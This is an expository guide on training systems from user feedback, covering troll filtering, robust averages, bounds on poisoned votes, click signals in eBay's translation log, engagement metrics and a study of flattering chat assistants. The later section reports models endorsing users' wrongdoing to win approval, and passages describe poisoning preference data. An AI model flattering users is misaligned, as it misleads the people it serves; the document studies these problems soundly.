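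The researchers built a test in which a classifier learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using only 200 training examples, about ten from each user. Half of the users were simulated trolls. The method splits the examples into parts. For each part, it trains a model on the other parts and uses it to predict the labels of that part. It then removes users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, removes any other examples that disagree, and trains the classifier on what is left.

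The table gives the classifier's error rate on clean test messages. In the second column, trolls reversed 80% of their labels. In the third, they labelled 80% of their messages at random. In the fourth, they submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and marked them all as safe.

| Filter | Reversed labels | Random labels | Disguised unsafe messages | Honest users only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
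| None | 31% | 16% | 21% | 4% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 19% | 8% | 31% | 5% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 13% | 38% | 6% |
| Remove both | 12% | 8% | 28% | 5% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

Removing both users and examples worked best overall. A single odd label could be a mistake, but several from the same user are more suspicious. Removing only users worked less well, because part-time trolls also give some correct labels.

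All three filters made results worse on the disguised messages. The training data contained no correctly labelled messages of that type, so the model could not learn that the labels were false. The false feedback in Hillel and colleagues' experiments could cause the same problem, because no honest user rated the invented animal.

Ju and colleagues also examined conversations from a public chatbot, BlenderBot 3. Crowd workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor, for example because they were off topic, nonsensical or rude. Considering a user's other messages again made the bad ones easier to find. Developers should not expect bad behaviour to be rare, although a rude message is different from a false rating.

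### Use averages that resist outliers

Another option is to keep every rating but limit the influence of extreme ones. Suppose the four honest ratings from the earlier example are 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the two false ones are 1 and 1. The mean is 3.33, but the median is 4. A *trimmed mean* drops an equal number of ratings from each end before averaging. Here it is 3.5 after dropping one from each end and 4 after dropping two.

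These averages help only when fewer than half of a title's ratings are false, and they can't help a title with only one rating. The median also discards information from honest ratings. If 60% of shoppers give a title five stars and 40% give it one star because the translation misled them, the median is still five.

Developers can apply similar rules to training. *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Wang, 2024) studies search systems in which each user's device learns from that user's clicks and sends back only a proposed change to the ranking model. The system can combine the proposals with a median or trimmed mean, or use a rule called Krum, which picks the proposal closest to its neighbours. Wang tested these defences with 10% to 40% of the devices attacking, and also with none attacking to see how much the defences reduce performance when they aren't needed.

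### A proved limit on an attacker's influence

Most of these defences come without guarantees. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, prove a limit for a method that never trains on individual ratings. It proposes a small change to the model and compares versions, for instance by letting users vote, and uses only the result of each comparison to choose the next change. With *b* comparisons, *s* voters in each, and an attacker who can alter *m* votes per comparison, their theorem states:

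chance that the attacker changes the final model ≤ *b*(2*m* + 1) / √(2π*s*)

A few false votes can change the outcome only when the honest vote is nearly tied. Even if users have no overall preference, the two totals will usually differ by chance, and the typical margin grows with the square root of the number of voters. With a million voters, one side's total typically differs from half a million by about 500 votes, so ten false votes will rarely decide the outcome. The factor *b* appears because the attacker gets a new opportunity in each comparison.

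The published formula seems too low when users are evenly split. With 100 users and one false vote, the attacker can change the result about 16% of the time, but the formula gives 12%. The gap grows with the number of false votes, but the true rate stays below twice the formula's value, so doubling that value gives a safe upper limit.

Suppose a company runs 100 comparisons with a million votes each. An attacker who controls one vote in each comparison has at most a 24% chance, after doubling, of changing the final model. With six votes in each comparison, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The company needs about a hundred times as many voters to tolerate ten times as many false votes.

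The limit is pessimistic because it allows for a near tie in every comparison. An attacker who changes the final model also won't necessarily get the one they wanted. But the method only supplements ordinary training, and Labiad and colleagues tested it with a few hundred evaluations on mathematics problems, using scores rather than users' votes to choose between versions.

For more common training methods, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how many false preferences an attacker must add to impose a chosen behaviour. It assumes the attacker knows everything about the training setup. Frequent releases also create a risk, because attackers can see what worked and adjust. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on the damage such attackers can do, but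 so far only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers.

### Protect honest minorities

Every defence that looks for unusual raters will also catch some honest ones. A test that flags the most unusual 1% of honest users would flag about 10,000 people on a site with a million of them, and people with uncommon tastes would be more likely to be flagged. In Ju and colleagues' test with reversed labels, the best filter found 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed came from trolling.

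Low agreement between raters is poor evidence that they are acting in bad faith. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students were committed to the task, had clear instructions and could take as long as they liked, but their agreement never rose above a kappa of 0.28. eBay's experts also barely agreed with one another. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing users' overall rankings of the models instead of their individual votes, since people who disagree about single answers often agree about which model is better. Asking users to give reasons would also discourage careless votes.

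On a shopping site, the minority may speak a different variety of the language. The Spanish title for eBay's car charger begins with "Coche", the usual word for car in Spain, while many Latin Americans say "carro" or "auto". If most raters come from Spain, a filter could treat Latin American complaints about such words as unreliable and delete them. The translations would get worse for those shoppers, and the remaining ratings would look more consistent.

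Before deleting anything, the developer should check whether the filter removes some regions or language groups more often than others, and have bilingual experts grade a sample of the disputed titles without seeing the ratings. The removed users' objections are also worth reading. A filter would probably have removed the one-star rating for eBay's bean seeds, although that shopper's objection was reasonable.

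## Test whether clicks reflect fluency or adequacy

Screening removes careless and dishonest raters, but even honest, attentive shoppers can judge only what is on the screen. eBay's search results showed a Spanish title, a photograph and a price. Shoppers could notice that a title was clumsy, but they couldn't compare it with the English original to see whether it was wrong.

eBay gives the example of a "Gucci fake snake leather purse". The snake leather is fake, but a system that groups the words wrongly may offer a fake Gucci. The company calls such translations "the most dangerous because they sound correct and believable". If a shopper clicks one, the mistranslation enters the log as a success.

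### What readers notice without the source

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) measured how bad translations affect trust. They analysed responses from 89 people in the United States, who each read five machine-translated news passages and saw a human translation after each one. For the fourth passage, each person got either a good translation, a garbled one, or one that read well but had the wrong meaning. The garbled translation cut the average trust score for the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one had no significant effect, even after readers had seen the human version.

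This was a pilot with one example of each kind of error. Half of the otherwise careful readers misunderstood the garbled passage, so they may have been reacting to more than clumsy wording. The survey also didn't check whether people understood the human translation, and some may never have realised that the machine translation had misled them.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 452 museum visitors. Each visitor read short Spanish messages with English translations, judged the translations, and picked which of two photographs matched each message. The researchers randomly assigned visitors to see fluency errors, harmless adequacy errors, or adequacy errors that pointed to the wrong photograph. For example, one message meant "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages", but its translation began "Write letters and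 signs", which fits a photograph of sticky notes better than the correct photograph of a decorated floor.

Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the fluency errors but not the adequacy errors, and they chose the wrong photograph more often when the translation was misleading. The type of error did not significantly affect visitors' confidence in their choices.

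Visitors who knew no Spanish didn't reliably notice even the fluency errors, which casts some doubt on the idea that anybody can judge fluency. English speakers had spotted those errors in an earlier test of the material. But there were only 63 such visitors, split across three conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. At least one of the fluency errors was also an error of meaning, because the translation turned a string instrument into a "bristle instrument".

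Showing raters the source doesn't always help them judge adequacy. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, rated English texts that had supposedly been translated into Chinese and back, with the originals in view. For simple stories, the more faithful version scored 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius, the difference was only 0.02 points, although the faithful version shared far more of the original's vocabulary. The researchers tested the two versions in different periods, so the groups may not be strictly comparable. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that seeing the English title was enough to make eBay's star ratings measure adequacy.

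Professional translators are much better at judging translations without the source. Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, asked four of them to check Portuguese translations of travel reviews and eBay help pages, first without the English and a week later with it. The translators' average ratings hardly changed. The researchers judged that 325 of the 333 reported errors were visible in the Portuguese alone, often because of the context. For example, one review of the Great Wall of China used three different words for "wall", including the word for the wall of a room. The other eight errors included omissions and plausible substitutions, such as a "steep" ridge that became "incredible".

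The averages hide some large differences. One translator found 6 errors in a set of texts without access to the English and 17 with it. Shoppers also aren't professional translators, and a product title gives them much less context than a whole page.

However, fluency may matter less in product titles than in news. Kreutzer and colleagues note that most eBay titles are strings of keywords, so shoppers may not mind awkward wording. None of these reader studies measured clicks on product titles, and it is unclear how far their results apply to eBay.

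The problem has probably grown as translation systems have improved. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts checked how three commercial language models translated the ancient Greek physician Galen. The paper warns that fluent text can hide serious errors in technical terms from readers who don't know the source language. Product titles also contain many technical terms. When every translation reads well, fluency can't explain much of the variation in clicks, and shoppers can't see most of the remaining differences in quality.

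If clicks reward fluency alone, a system trained on them might become less accurate. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) finds a tradeoff between accuracy and naturalness for every measure of accuracy it considers.

### What eBay's reward measured

eBay's researchers did not reward the click itself, but the overlap between a clicked title and the shopper's query. Their paper defines this score in two steps:

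match(*w*, **q**) = 1 if the query **q** contains the word *w*, and 0 otherwise

recall(**y**, **q**) = (1/*T*) × Σ match(*y*ₜ, **q**)

Here **y** is the translated title, *y*ₜ is its *t*-th word, and *T* is the number of words in the title.

Something is wrong with this formula, because it doesn't give the bicycle lock title's score. The title scored 0.5 because it had "bicicleta" but used "cerradura" instead of "candado". But it has 16 words, including "bicicleta" twice, so the printed formula gives 2/16 = 0.125.

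In the paper's text and table, the score is the share of *query* words that appear in the title. Kreutzer and colleagues say that titles scoring 1 contain all the query words, and they count 61,965 of these, or 38% of the log. Under the printed formula, a title could score 1 only if every word in it came from the query, which is implausible for so many product titles. Anyone who copies that formula will penalise titles for every detail the shopper didn't ask for.

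Some invented variations on the bicycle lock title show what each version of the score rewards:

| Spanish title | Share of query words found | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| The logged title | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| The same title with "candado" instead of "cerradura" | 2/2 = 1 | 3/16 ≈ 0.19 |
| That corrected title with its words in random order | 2/2 = 1 | 3/16 ≈ 0.19 |
| "Candado de bicicleta sin alarma" (bicycle lock without alarm) | 2/2 = 1 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
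| "Candado bicicleta" | 2/2 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 |

The real lock has an alarm, so the fourth title is false, but it still gets a perfect score on the share of query words found.

The reward measures whether a title uses the shopper's words for the product. This is part of adequacy, because the shopper's word is often the right one. Before training with the query-match reward, the system translated "attachment" in a drill's title as "adjuntos", which suggests files attached to an email. After training, it used "accesorio".

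The reward doesn't depend on word order, grammar or any detail the shopper didn't type. If someone searches for "cargador coche" (car charger), a title with both words scores 1 even if it omits the voltage or names the wrong phone. In another step, the researchers replaced numbers and product specifications with placeholders, which gave sizes some protection. *Toward a full-scale neural machine translation in production* (Levin, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar remedy at the travel company Booking.com, where a system had turned a 55-minute car ride into a 5-minute one.

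For training, Kreutzer and colleagues scored each word of a title separately and relaxed the match to allow for users' spelling. A title word *w* also counts if its edit distance from a query word, meaning the number of letters one would have to change, add or delete, is less than

max(3, 0.3 × length of *w*)

This rule allows two edits in words of up to ten letters, so "plasticas" typed without its accent still matches "plásticas". But taken literally, the rule also accepts "casa" (house) for "caja" (box), and "sin" (without) for "con" (with).

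Scoring only clicked titles also excludes any title so bad that nobody clicked it. A title with a missing word gets a low score only if a shopper clicked it anyway, so the log can't show how many clicks a mistranslation prevented.

### Two titles after training

Training with this reward raised both query match and BLEU, but some titles still lost information. Kreutzer and colleagues give two examples from the trained system.

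The first product is a set of makeup brushes. The logging system translated "brushes" as "pinceles", while the trained system used "brochas", the word in some shoppers' queries. For the query "brochas unicornio", exact matching scores the logged title 0 and the new title 1. But the new title mistranslates "foundation", the cosmetic, as "fundación", a charitable foundation, where the logged title correctly has "base". The new title is at least better than the one the system produced before training on eBay's log, which had "galletas de maquillaje" (makeup biscuits).

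The other product is a pack of plastic shoe boxes for men and women, and the query was "cajas plasticas para zapatos" (plastic boxes for shoes). The trained system's title leaves out "women". It also picks up "para" (for) from the query but puts it in the wrong place, so the title begins roughly "12 × for men plastic shoes". With exact matching, the score rises from 1/4 for the logged title to 3/4, and half of that rise comes from the misplaced "para". The new title also translates "clear" better, as "transparente" instead of "claro", but this doesn't raise the reward because the shopper hadn't typed "transparente".

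The researchers chose these titles to illustrate the difficulties of translating product listings, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

### Insert errors and compare the clicks

To find out what clicks register, a shop can put known errors into titles and see which ones lose clicks. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* can't answer this question, because eBay's new system may have improved fluency and adequacy together. A test could work as follows:

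1. Professional translators write a correct, fluent title for each of a few hundred products.
2. They make a second version with one fluency error, such as a wrong verb ending or scrambled word order, and keep all the information intact.
3. They make a third version with one adequacy error, such as a wrong size or a missing "for women", in normal wording.
4. Bilingual experts score every version for adequacy and fluency separately. The translators replace any version in which the error changed both scores.
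5. Each participant sees one version of each product, chosen at random. The photograph, price and position stay the same.
6. The researchers compare the click rates with the experts' scores.

Automatic scores can't replace the experts, since *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that most of them lean towards adequacy.

An imitation shop with paid participants is the safest place for the test, because nobody can buy anything and the researchers can explain the false titles afterwards. On a live site, a false title could lead a customer to buy the wrong size.

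A shop that wants results from real customers can use errors already in its titles instead of adding new ones. If an audit finds more bad titles than the translators can fix at once, they can fix them in random order and compare clicks on the corrected titles with clicks on those still waiting. They should correct dangerous errors, such as a wrong voltage, immediately and leave those titles out of the comparison.

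Adequacy errors need careful design because they change what the title offers. Levin and colleagues give the example of "Parking is available" becoming "There is free parking". This error would probably attract clicks for reasons unrelated to translation quality. Experimenters should therefore insert some errors that make the product sound better and some that make it sound worse, and report the results for each separately.

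It also matters whether the error affects something the participant is looking for. Someone searching for size 42 shoes will skip a title that lists size 41, even without knowing the size was mistranslated, but may never notice that the material is wrong. If participants have a specific task, such as finding a bicycle lock with an alarm, the researchers can put some errors in details the task mentions and others elsewhere.

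Suppose each page shows five listings and participants click one, so an average listing gets 20% of the clicks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15% at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 900 page views for each version. With three versions and 20 pages per participant, that is about 135 people. The real number would be somewhat higher because clicks by the same person aren't independent.

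Showing that adequacy errors have almost no effect takes much more data. With 900 page views per version, the 95% confidence interval around a difference of zero is about ±3.7 percentage points, so adequacy errors could still be reducing a listing's clicks by a noticeable fraction. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point takes about 12,300 page views per version.

The errors should also be about equally serious. If they aren't, the researchers can estimate how clicks change with each expert score:

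click rate = product average + *a* × adequacy score + *f* × fluency score

If a fluency error lowers the fluency score by one point and the click rate by 5 percentage points, *f* is 5. If an adequacy error lowers the adequacy score by two points and the click rate by 1 percentage point, *a* is 0.5. Clicks would then be ten times as sensitive to a point of fluency as to a point of adequacy.

| Effect of fluency errors on clicks | Effect of adequacy errors on clicks | What it suggests |
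|---|---|---|
| Fewer clicks | Little or no change | Clicks reflect fluency. Training on them could reward titles that read well but are wrong. |
| Fewer clicks | Fewer clicks | Clicks reflect both. Check whether the adequacy effect comes only from details people were searching for. |
| Little or no change | Fewer clicks | Shoppers tolerate clumsy titles and look for facts. Clicks may be useful for the facts they look for. |
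| Little or no change | Little or no change | The photograph and price may decide most clicks, or the errors may be too small to matter. |
| Any | More clicks | Some false titles attract shoppers. Training directly on clicks would encourage them. |

The researchers should also calculate the query-match reward for every version. An error that leaves the query words unchanged can't affect this reward, so if such an error reduced clicks, the clicks would contain information that eBay's score discarded.

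### Look for adequacy errors in other records

A buyer may discover a wrong size only when the parcel arrives. The museum experiment suggests that people react to adequacy errors once they see the consequences. Xiao and colleagues told visitors after each choice whether they had picked the right photograph. Visitors who had seen misleading translations were slightly less willing to use the translator again than those who had seen harmless adequacy errors, with averages of 2.90 and 3.00 on a five-point scale.

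"Item not as described" returns are the obvious record to check, though they may have nothing to do with the translation. eBay can evidently measure the rate of these returns for individual listings, since it says it may remove listings where the rate is unusually high. To reduce these returns, eBay advises sellers to look for hidden defects, manufacturing flaws and missing items.

Comparing buyers of the same product helps to separate these causes. Suppose 2% of buyers who read the English title return a lock as "not as described", compared with 5% of those who read the Spanish title. Defective stock should affect both groups about equally, so the translation may be at fault. Damage during longer shipping could also explain the gap, so the shop should compare buyers in the same country, or check whether returns fall after it corrects the title. Buyers' stated reasons also help, since "wrong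 size" points to the title more clearly than "arrived broken".

Returns and complaints come only from people who bought the product, so the shop won't hear from a woman who skips the shoe boxes because the title mentions only men. To find errors that put buyers off, the shop has to compare the translation with the source.

Booking.com automated part of this comparison. Levin and colleagues trained one classifier to identify what an English sentence says about parking and another to do the same for its German translation. If only one classified the parking as free, the system flagged the translation. Each sensitive subject needs its own pair of classifiers, and classifiers make mistakes, so a person should check the flagged translations.

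In a more general method, a language model writes questions about the source text and answers them twice, once from the source and once from the translation after another system has turned it back into the original language. If the answers differ, the translation may contain an error. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested this with 73 English speakers who had to decide whether Spanish health information was safe to share. They decided correctly 76.5% of the time with a table of questions and answers, 71.6% with only the back-translation, and 64.7% when the system highlighted suspected errors in the Spanish. Even with the table, they were better at approving good translations than at catching bad ones.

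On a shopping site, sellers could do this check for titles they can't read. A seller who knows the lock has an alarm will see that something is wrong if the answer to "Does the lock have an alarm?" is "no".

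## Check satisfaction after the click

Shoppers click a title before seeing the full listing, so the click reflects what they expected to find. If the listing disappoints them, the click still counts as a success. *Clicks can be Cheating* (2020), a paper on recommendation systems, separates the features users see before a click from those they see after it. On a shopping site, users see the full description only after clicking, and the product arrives days later.

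Chat assistants usually show the whole answer at once, so users normally read it before giving a thumbs-up. But they haven't yet tried the advice, so the thumbs-up is still partly a prediction that it will work.

### Misleading titles

When a system learns from clicks, exaggerated titles have an advantage. According to *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), clickbait was one of the first recognised failures of recommendation systems, because early systems favoured whatever users were most likely to click. Translations that make a product sound better than it is, such as "leather purse" for an imitation leather one, could gain the same advantage without anybody intending it.

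Facebook has compared how often people click a post with how often they share it, presumably because few people share an article that disappointed them. Most large platforms later trained classifiers on examples people had labelled as clickbait. The system in *Neural News Recommendation with Negative Feedback* (2021) treats a very quick read as a sign that the headline attracted the reader but the article didn't. *Clicks can be Cheating* judges recommendations only on clicks that ended in a like, which leaves out satisfied readers who don't press like.

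A shop can count the purchases that customers keep, but it has to decide whether to count them per click or per view. Here are some invented figures for three titles of the same product:

| Title | Clicks per 1,000 views | Kept purchases per 1,000 views | Kept purchases per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises too much | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Exact | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Hard to understand | 5 | 2 | 40% |

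Rewarding clicks favours product titles that promise too much. Rewarding purchases per click favours titles that are hard to understand, because only determined buyers open them. Shoppers are best served by accurate titles, which are favoured when the reward is purchases per view.

### Searches that succeed without a click

Someone who searches for the weather in New York can read the forecast on the results page and leave. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called this *good abandonment* and estimated how common it was at Google. They sampled searches from 2008 that the user had not followed with a click or another search within 24 hours. For each one, they judged from the query whether an ideal results page could have met the need. These are the shares that it could have, or might have:

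| Country | On phones | On computers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

The figures are upper limits. When the researchers looked at Google's actual results for these searches, they found a clear or possible answer for 70% of those on phones and 56% of those on computers. They also had to guess what each person wanted, so the true number of satisfied users is unknown. Still, counting every search without a click as a failure would clearly be a mistake.

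Improving a results page can therefore reduce clicks. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, note that search companies try to satisfy phone users without a click. A precise product title can have the same effect, because a shopper who needs another size moves on without opening the listing. The title saves her time, but eBay's log would not record that benefit.

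### Reading time

A common correction is to count only clicks that lead to a long visit, usually at least 30 seconds. The threshold comes from a 2005 study by Fox and co-authors, who collected ratings from searchers through a browser plugin and found that time on the page correlated with satisfaction.

Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) found in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* that a single dwell-time threshold is too crude. The 30-second rule misclassifies two of their examples. One person searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm", spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page and was probably dissatisfied. Another wanted a side dish to go with chicken parmesan and was probably satisfied after 19 seconds.

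To measure how well reading time predicts satisfaction, the researchers asked assessors to label clicks from a commercial search engine's log as satisfied or dissatisfied. The assessors labeled 82.8% as satisfied. The researchers then kept equal numbers of each, 3,204 clicks in all, so that guessing would be right half the time.

| Information used to predict satisfaction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reading time | 56.8% |
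| Facts about the query and page, such as topic and reading difficulty | 73.7% |
| Both | 74.2% |
| Both, plus estimates of how long satisfied and dissatisfied people stay on such a page | 80.7% |

The estimates in the last row take the kind of page into account. Suppose that, on pages like the medical one, 2% of satisfied visitors and 3% of dissatisfied ones leave after about 55 seconds. If the two groups are equally common, a visitor who leaves then has a 2/(2 + 3) = 40% chance of being satisfied.

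Reading time alone was barely better than guessing. Much of the accuracy came from knowing the kind of query and page, and five of the eleven added estimates don't depend on how long the visitor stayed. Predictions based on the kind of query and page can help a search engine find the subjects it handles badly, but they are less useful as a reward, which has to distinguish better from worse answers to the same request.

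The assessors also weren't the searchers, so they estimated satisfaction from the query, the searches before and after it, and the page. The reading times are rough too, because the log measured the time until the next click or search, which includes any time the person spent away from the page. Kim, Awadallah and colleagues (2014) examine how estimates of reading time depend on where the company records it in *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction*.

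A chat assistant trained to increase reading time could learn to pad its answers, because long or confusing answers take longer to read.

### When people do more than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that behaviour can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. Its example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, even though the guest would rather have it out of reach. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

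Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's wishes as what the user really wants. The user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos:

- While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v* on average. It also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*.
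- When that interest ends, the impulsive self may carry on. Each item tempts it into one more with probability *p*, which the paper calls *moreishness*.

The expected results are

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the extra ones. If *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the user wants five items on average and gains 10 from them. Making the content more moreish has this effect:

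| Moreishness *p* | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off by 1.5, so the user stops visiting. The company sees engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

A session of 14 items can also be a good sign. If *p* is 0 and *q* is about 0.93, the user wants all 14 and gains 28 from them. The company can't tell from session length alone which situation it is in.

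Engagement can also be misleading when users aren't acting on impulse, because they may spend longer on content that is less useful. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chat assistant has the same fault if it takes six turns to give an answer that needed only one.

They also prove that maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising users' benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Their model is mathematical, so we can't use it to work out how often real products meet those conditions.

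### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter by comparing its feed, which was built on predicted engagement, with what users said they wanted to see. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

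The algorithm's tweets did slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. Its political tweets did worse than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Participants judged that the algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24).

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. So the algorithm increased use while showing people political tweets they said they wanted less. The audit didn't record which tweets participants would have clicked, so it compares their stated wishes with the algorithm's choices, not with their behaviour.

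Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they wanted most. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided.

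The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and answering questions about 20 tweets is tiring. The third feed was also limited to those 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that posts express with the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held. They attribute the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with.

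### Flattering assistants

Asking users directly doesn't always help, because people may sincerely approve of an answer that is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined how assistants respond to people's accounts of their own behaviour. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, the assistants endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

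One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) describes a person who left rubbish in a park that had no bins. Reddit users said to take it home, but a model told the person, "You did the best you could."

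The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a flattering or a critical model.

People who got the flattering version felt 25% to 62% more in the right, depending on the experiment, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got the critical version. The people who got the flattering version also rated the answers 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

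A thumbs-up button would therefore have rewarded the flattering model. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users too much. Asking participants whether the model was fair might not have helped, since they often described the flattering model as "objective" or "honest". Making the tone warmer or more neutral did not significantly change how right people felt they were or how much they wanted to make amends.

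The effects in the live chats were smaller than the percentages suggest. On a seven-point scale, flattery lowered willingness to repair the conflict by about half a point and raised the quality rating by about the same amount. No participant compared the two versions directly, so "preferred" here means one group gave higher ratings than the other.

The study also had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery doing harm and how much from criticism doing good. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, in which case fewer apologies would be no loss. The study measured intentions straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show how many people later regretted taking the advice, or whether they would then have rated it lower.

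Newer models may flatter less. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on the problem. But people gave the ratings, so training on them would still favour flattery.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes letting people see the consequences of an answer before they rate it. The paper argues that immediate feedback depends on what the user expects to happen, and an assistant can raise those expectations without improving the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so the method simulates them. In the paper's theoretical analysis, hindsight generally reduces this problem. The quality of the ratings still depends on how accurate the simulation is.

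### Why surveys don't replace behaviour

Surveys can also mislead if satisfied and dissatisfied users answer at different rates. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but only 1% of satisfied users answer a survey, compared with 3% of dissatisfied ones. The survey will show 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) = 57% satisfaction. If a better system satisfies 90% of users, the survey will show 75%. Both figures are too low, but they rank the systems correctly. The ranking is reliable only if each group's response rate is the same under both systems.

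Surveys also collect little data. Even with an unbiased sample, a company needs about 6,000 answers per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 80% to 82%. Kleinberg and colleagues note that platforms typically have orders of magnitude more behavioural data than survey answers, so few platforms could train on surveys alone.

Stated wishes can mislead too. A man who says he wants documentaries but watches comedies every evening may have poor self-control, or he may like comedies and be embarrassed to say so. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's reflective preferences are the right ones to follow, which is reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling but less obviously so for someone who doesn't. On Twitter, following users' stated wishes would have hidden more of the other side's opinions from them.

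Behaviour is often better evidence when the user has to give something up. A buyer who pays for a bicycle lock and keeps it gives stronger evidence of satisfaction than one who ticks "satisfied" on a form, although the purchase is mostly evidence about the lock. A programmer who leaves an assistant's code in a project for a month has had time to find its faults.

### Choose a later measure

| Measure | What it adds | How it can mislead |
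|---|---|---|
| Survey straight after use | Can ask about the output itself, and can reach people who never click or copy | Few people answer, and they may reward flattery |
| Survey days or weeks later | People know how the purchase or advice turned out | Even fewer answer, and they may have forgotten the details |
| Returns | Can reveal errors that buyers couldn't see in the title | They cover only buyers, and many have other causes |
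| Repeated searches | Plentiful, and no extra effort for the user | People who give up don't search again, and people who succeed may search out of curiosity |
| Continued use | Reflects a decision to come back | Habit, flattery, prices and a lack of alternatives also bring people back |

Repeated searches are the easiest signal to collect. Kim and colleagues labelled 104,000 clicks automatically by assuming that users who reworded their query afterwards were dissatisfied and the others were satisfied. They called these labels a crude estimate, but using them improved their predictions of the assessors' judgements. A shop using this method has to distinguish "candado bicicleta" followed by "candado para bici", which suggests failure, from "candado bicicleta" followed by "casco bicicleta" (bicycle helmet), which may mean that the shopper has found a lock.

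Continued use is a better measure of a whole product than of a single output. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to visit at all, so a fall in the number of visitors can reveal a problem that long sessions hide. But the fall comes only after the damage is done, and a shopper's return next month is almost no evidence about one title. Meta has used retention in a more limited way, to choose which signal to train on. Even this use calls for caution, because flattered users in the flattery experiments were more inclined to return.

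A small survey can show whether plentiful behavioural data is safe to use. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that increase engagement also increase reported satisfaction. If they do, the company can rely more on its behavioural data. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. The company can also ask people how long they wanted to spend and compare the answers with how long they stayed. It shouldn't aim to reduce the difference to zero, because people who never visit also have no regrets about the time they spent.

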